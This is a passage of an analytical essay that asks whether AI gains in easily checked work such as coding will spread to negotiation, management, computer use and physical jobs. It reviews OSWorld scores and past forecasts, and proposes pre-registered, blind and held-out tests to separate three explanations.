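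Negotiation doesn't require a robot, but useful data are hard to get. Records usually show the price the two sides agreed on, but not the worst price each would have accepted. A developer can make AI models bargain with one another millions of times, though this may mostly teach them to beat other models. A simulation may also leave out the reasons that a union and an employer have to keep their promises when they will meet again next year. A company must also allow the agent to commit the company's money.

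In management, the main obstacle is how long it takes to learn from a decision. A reorganisation may take a year to show results, so one company can try only one a year, however fast an AI system thinks. Developers could learn from thousands of companies at once, but they would differ in many ways, and few would let an AI system reorganise them as an experiment. AI research has a milder form of this problem. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

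### Learning from fewer examples

People who accept the third premise can reasonably reply that automated research could discover learning methods that need far less data from each domain. A student nurse learns to turn patients through some demonstrations and supervised practice, so it is possible to learn the skill from few examples.

Researchers can also measure how quickly a model learns by showing it ten examples of an unfamiliar task and scoring it on the eleventh. They can then keep whichever training method produces the best scores. The search for better learning methods is therefore partly a well-specified task, the kind of work where METR found an acceleration. Progress on benchmarks could thus lead to models that learn new tasks faster, including tasks that have no benchmark.

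There are early signs that general improvement in AI can carry over to unfamiliar work. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 got better at robot tasks it had never explicitly trained on. A model that learned as fast as a good trainee might learn to negotiate from a few dozen supervised deals. It could also ask for information that nobody had written down.

But a student nurse has had about twenty years of practice at moving a human body, and knows from experience what pain is. A model would have to acquire equivalent knowledge some other way. Better learning methods also reduce the need for training data more than they reduce the need for proof of safety. A robot that learned to turn patients in one afternoon would still have to do it safely 30,000 times, unless the regulator accepted simulated trials.

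The third premise is therefore fairly plausible for hard-to-check computer work, such as negotiating by email or planning a budget. For physical work, it also requires progress in manufacturing, trials and regulation.

### How soon the effects would arrive

Some forecasts for AI research have very short timelines. Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. He thinks AI research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

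Two opposing effects determine whether the acceleration compounds. Better AI makes research faster, but each further improvement takes more work because the easy ideas are gone. Suppose every doubling of AI's ability doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how long later doublings take.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
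|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

In the first row, progress keeps accelerating, and any number of doublings would fit into four years unless something else limited progress. In the last row, progress slows down even though AI keeps speeding up research. One year of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to tell which row is closest to the truth, because the speedup may be a one-time boost from new tools.

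Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for the first row, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Computing power for experiments could become a bottleneck, since an agent that thinks of a hundred good experiments still needs chips to run them.

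Even if AI research became much faster, some domains would still reach human level later than others. Suppose a nursing robot needs four more years of AI research at the old pace, followed by five years of trials, manufacturing and approval. If the research goes ten times as fast, the wait falls from nine years to 5.4. A contract-review agent that needs the same four years of research, but only six months of testing and approval, would arrive in 0.9 years instead of 4.5.

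In that example, faster research brings both the agent and the robot sooner, but the wait for the robot goes from twice as long as the wait for the agent to six times as long. AI could also shorten the later stages, for instance by designing machines that are easier to build or by running more of a trial in simulation. Shumer was probably right that physical presence and licensing rules are not "permanent shields", but how long they last will depend partly on hospitals and regulators, which have their own reasons to move slowly.

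## What evidence would test the extrapolation

Some predictions about how AI would spread from one kind of work to another are now old enough to check. They are about operating a computer, one researcher's job and the general pace of AI progress. None was designed to distinguish between rival explanations, so researchers also need tests that are.

### Whether computer use caught up

METR found in July 2025 that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software but were growing about as fast. It was unclear then whether computer use would catch up or stagnate.

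Part of the evidence came from OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. People completed 72% of the tasks in the original study, and by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 83.5%. The two tests differed slightly because the developers repaired faulty tasks in July 2025, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*.

The successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim on an old web portal. It has to read the amount from messy receipts, trace the order through emails and bank records, respond to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. By 5 December 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, at 44.3%.

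These scores allow a rough check of METR's trend. If every task took 1.6 hours, and success fell with length as steeply as in METR's software tests, a score of 44.3% would correspond to a time horizon of about 74 minutes. A second run of Opus 5 at the same effort setting scored 31.4%, which would correspond to 39 minutes on the same assumptions. In early 2025 the horizon was about two minutes. If it had doubled every four months, as software horizons did then, it would have reached about 76 minutes by December 2026.

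Time horizons for computer use have therefore grown at roughly the same rate as those for software. Software horizons went from about 100 minutes to a working week over the same period, so computer-use horizons are still about 30 to 60 times shorter. This supports the prediction that growth rates would be similar, and is evidence against the idea that AI would not get better at using a screen.

The calculation is crude, and the scores are less comparable than they look. Neither of Opus 5's scores corresponds to a whole number of the 108 tasks, so the two runs may have left out different tasks. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading.

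Computer-use agents also fail for different reasons now. More than 75% of a sample of failures from the original OSWorld study involved inaccurate mouse clicks. In 2026 the agents handled the screen well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking, and skipped checks. These weaknesses affect almost any long piece of work, so a general improvement in planning and checking could now help computer use more than it would have in 2024.

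### Three tasks from one researcher's job

In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI tested AI on three tasks from Ho's own work and forecast when it would succeed. To succeed, the AI had to produce a result good enough to use, working alone except for two rounds of comments on the article.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
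| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Too many small errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Transfer a finished article to Epoch AI's website and newsletter software | Main text copied to the newsletter, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Epoch AI does not appear to have repeated these exact tasks, so it is uncertain whether AI could do them in early December. The best substitute is the wider test by Hong and colleagues in October, which included interactive data tools and short research reports. No model's work was good enough to use without changes, and Hong found the same in November with newer models. These results make success on the website and the article less likely, but they don't rule out success on the article, because Hong and colleagues gave the models no feedback.

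Repeating the website task would test how well METR's time horizons predict AI success on a real software project with many parts. Ho guessed that the website would take a person several days. Ho expected AI to reach time horizons of about a day by the end of the year, but METR reported about a working week in November. By time horizon alone, AI should now have a good chance of building the website.

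The publishing task has no comparable substitute. It takes Ho about two hours, slightly longer than the median task in OSWorld 2.0, where the best agent still fails more than half the time. The 10% forecast may therefore prove too low.

Failure at all three tasks would be only weak evidence about Ho's judgement, because Ho's own figures imply a 77% chance of that result if the tasks are independent (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9). The order in which AI masters the tasks would be more informative. Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website but expects AI to master the article last, because good writing is hard to measure and software is more lucrative for AI companies. If AI mastered the article first, that would be evidence against the view that ease of checking and money determine the order.

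### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from about the previous 18 months with what happened. The forecasters included AI researchers, company leaders, Todd and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
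| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
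| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None by October 2026 |

Some people made the opposite error and expected progress too soon. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an especially fast path to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

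Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon slow down, but much weaker evidence that success in one domain spreads to others. The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The forecast about GDP and employment, which was the closest to general automation, was right.

The errors are not independent either. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who guessed that it wouldn't would have been too cautious about mathematics, programming and revenue, so the five errors are closer to a single error.

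### Three explanations to test

Three explanations fit much of the evidence so far:

- *General ability*: one underlying ability is rising and improves AI's work in every domain, and employers hand over the work soon afterwards.
- *Verifiable work*: AI improves quickly where results are easy to check, and much more slowly elsewhere.
- *Organisational limits*: AI's ability is general, but employers, customers and licensing rules hold back automation for years.

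Results in mathematics and coding cannot show which of these explanations is right, because all three predict success there. The tests below concern computer work. Testing the extrapolation to physical work would also require trials with robots.

### Naming the domains first

In a fair test, researchers would draw occupations at random, weighted by how many people work in them. They would publish the list, their forecasts and the pass mark before trying any model, and publish every result afterwards. These steps would prevent the selection effect. If the draw produced a mostly physical occupation, the researchers should report it as untested instead of quietly replacing it.

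Researchers should record in advance which occupations have easily checked results. Otherwise, whenever AI succeeded at an unexpected task, a supporter of the verifiable-work explanation could say that the task had been checkable all along.

The main cost is experts' time. Ho estimates that the human work on GDPval's 1,320 tasks cost about $700,000, at seven hours per task and $75 an hour, not counting several rounds of review. At the same rates, a test of 20 occupations with 30 tasks each would cost $315,000. With only 30 tasks, a score of 50% in one occupation would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points, so the test could show a broad pattern but not rank similar occupations.

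### Keeping occupations out of training

Developers can still train for a domain that is named in advance. In a stronger test, researchers would randomly choose ten of 20 similar occupations for a model to practise and keep the other ten out of its specialised training and out of public benchmarks. If scores rose by 20 points in the first ten and by 15 in the others, most of the gain would be general. A rise of only 2 points in the others would suggest that each occupation needs its own training.

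A model can look more capable than it is if it has already seen the test questions or very similar ones, a problem called contamination. OpenAI checked for this with a test in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the existing test but 39% on flaws from the previous three months, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

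A check with a video game was more reassuring. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the hardest level of Slay the Spire, a strategy game nearly a decade old, and 35% at the hardest level of its 2026 sequel. The sequel's hardest level is easier, but only slightly so for the best human players, who win about 95% of games there and 85% in the original. Astra's skill evidently did not depend only on what people had written about the old game.

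Keeping whole occupations out of training is harder than writing new questions. Pretraining includes textbooks on almost every profession, so a developer could withhold only practice tasks and users' data. Outsiders could not easily verify this, and the developer would give up improvements that customers might pay for. Researchers could instead run the experiment on an open model, as Ritchie and colleagues did with office work and software, though a smaller model may generalise less well than the leading ones.

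### Measuring the lag behind coding

The lag is the time between AI reaching a given standard in coding and reaching the same standard in another domain. Today's benchmark scores cannot measure it because the tests differ too much. On the benchmarks Snorkel AI lists, the best score for legal work is 46.0%, while the best scores on two software tests are 47.6% and 16.6%.

A better measure would be the date when an agent first matches professionals on half of a domain's projects. Suppose this happened in coding in January 2026 and in law in January 2027. Researchers could then check whether law also reached a higher standard, such as 80% of projects, 12 months after coding did. A stable or shrinking lag would favour the general-ability explanation, while a growing lag in hard-to-check work would favour the verifiable-work explanation.

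Tests that become too easy can hide how far other domains lag behind coding. Once scores on a coding test are close to 100%, other domains seem to catch up even if coding is still improving faster. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a study that found signs that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks had become too easy. To track the lag, researchers would have to keep adding harder tasks in every domain.

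A higher score might also come from new tools rather than a better model. Most of the official agents in OSWorld 2.0 worked only through the screen, but *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also let its agent type commands and run scripts. Researchers could separate the two effects by rerunning an old model whenever the tools change. If the old model's score rises from 10% to 18% with the new tools, and a new model scores 30% with them, roughly 8 of the 20 points gained come from the tools.

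### Blind judgement of real work

Automatic scoring can accept wrong answers. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the scoring program checks only the stops along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route. XLANG Lab looked for such faults by having people and agents attempt every task, but finding them is much harder for work such as design or strategy, where nobody can list all the good answers.

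Experts can judge an agent's work by comparing its files with a professional's without knowing which is which. They should also judge a second professional's work on the same projects, for comparison. The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, so commissioning them all again might cost about that much.

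Using several judges reduces errors if their mistakes are independent. If each is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. Using more judges doesn't correct a bias they all share, such as a preference for polished style. Judges may also recognise AI's work, so researchers should ask them to guess which version is AI's and treat the test as not blind if they usually guess right.

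### Tracking work that nobody corrects

To find out whether employers automate the work, researchers would need to measure how much paid work agents deliver without a person completing or correcting it. Employers in different sectors could report this monthly for each occupation. Specialists would then recheck a random sample of the work, since an employer may leave work uncorrected only because nobody noticed the mistakes.

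Any measure of the share of work done by agents has to count only work that people used to do. Suppose employees at a company write 100 important reports a year, and an agent starts producing 900 trivial ones that nobody would have paid for before. The agent would then produce 90% of the reports without having taken over any of the old work. Researchers could avoid this by fixing a list of tasks in advance and weighting each by what it originally cost. Persuading employers to share their records may be the hardest part, because the records would reveal costs and mistakes.

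Ho suggests a quicker method that anyone can use. People in many occupations would choose three tasks they do regularly, let AI attempt them, record what went wrong and forecast when it will succeed. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task. The results would depend on how skilfully people used AI, and some people might choose tasks they expected AI to fail. Picking tasks at random from last month's calendar would reduce this selection bias.

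### What each explanation predicts

| Test | General ability | Verifiable work | Organisational limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains named in advance | Scores rise in nearly all | Scores rise mainly where results are easy to check | Scores rise in nearly all |
| Occupations kept out of training | Gain nearly as much as the others | Hard-to-check ones gain little | Gain nearly as much as the others |
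| Lag behind coding | Stable or shrinking | Growing for hard-to-check work | Stable or shrinking |
| Blind judgement of real work | Agents match a second professional in most domains | Agents do so only where results are easy to check | Agents match a second professional in most domains |
| Paid work nobody corrects | Rises soon after test results, in most domains | Rises mainly in easily checked work | Stays low for years, especially where licences or liability matter |
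| Result that would count against it | Untrained occupations stay flat while coding keeps improving | Agents match professionals at design or strategy without special training for it | Employers hand over most work within a year of agents reaching human level |

General ability and organisational limits differ only in the row on paid work. No benchmark can separate them, however realistic it is.

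### Updating on the results

A *likelihood ratio* shows how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in all three explanations, so the odds are 1:1:1 in the order of the table. Researchers then find that agents have improved as much in untrained, hard-to-check occupations as in coding. The probability of this result might be 60% if either the general-ability or the organisational-limits explanation were true, and 15% if the verifiable-work explanation were true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4 for each of the first two explanations mentioned here over the verifiable-work explanation, and the odds become 4:1:4, or about 44%, 11% and 44%.

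Suppose that two years later employers still correct nearly all of the agents' work and that, given the first result, this had a probability of 20% under general ability and 80% under each of the other explanations. The first result made verifiable work unlikely, leaving odds of 4:1:4 for general ability, verifiable work and organisational limits. Multiplying these by 1:4:4 gives 4:4:16, or about 17%, 17% and 67%, which makes organisational limits the leading explanation.

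Contamination would considerably weaken the first step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the supposedly untrained occupations were in the training data, and that if they were, the result would have a 60% probability even under the verifiable-work explanation. The result's overall probability under that explanation then rises from 15% to 37.5%, the average of 15% and 60%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.6, so the same scores would barely help decide between the explanations.
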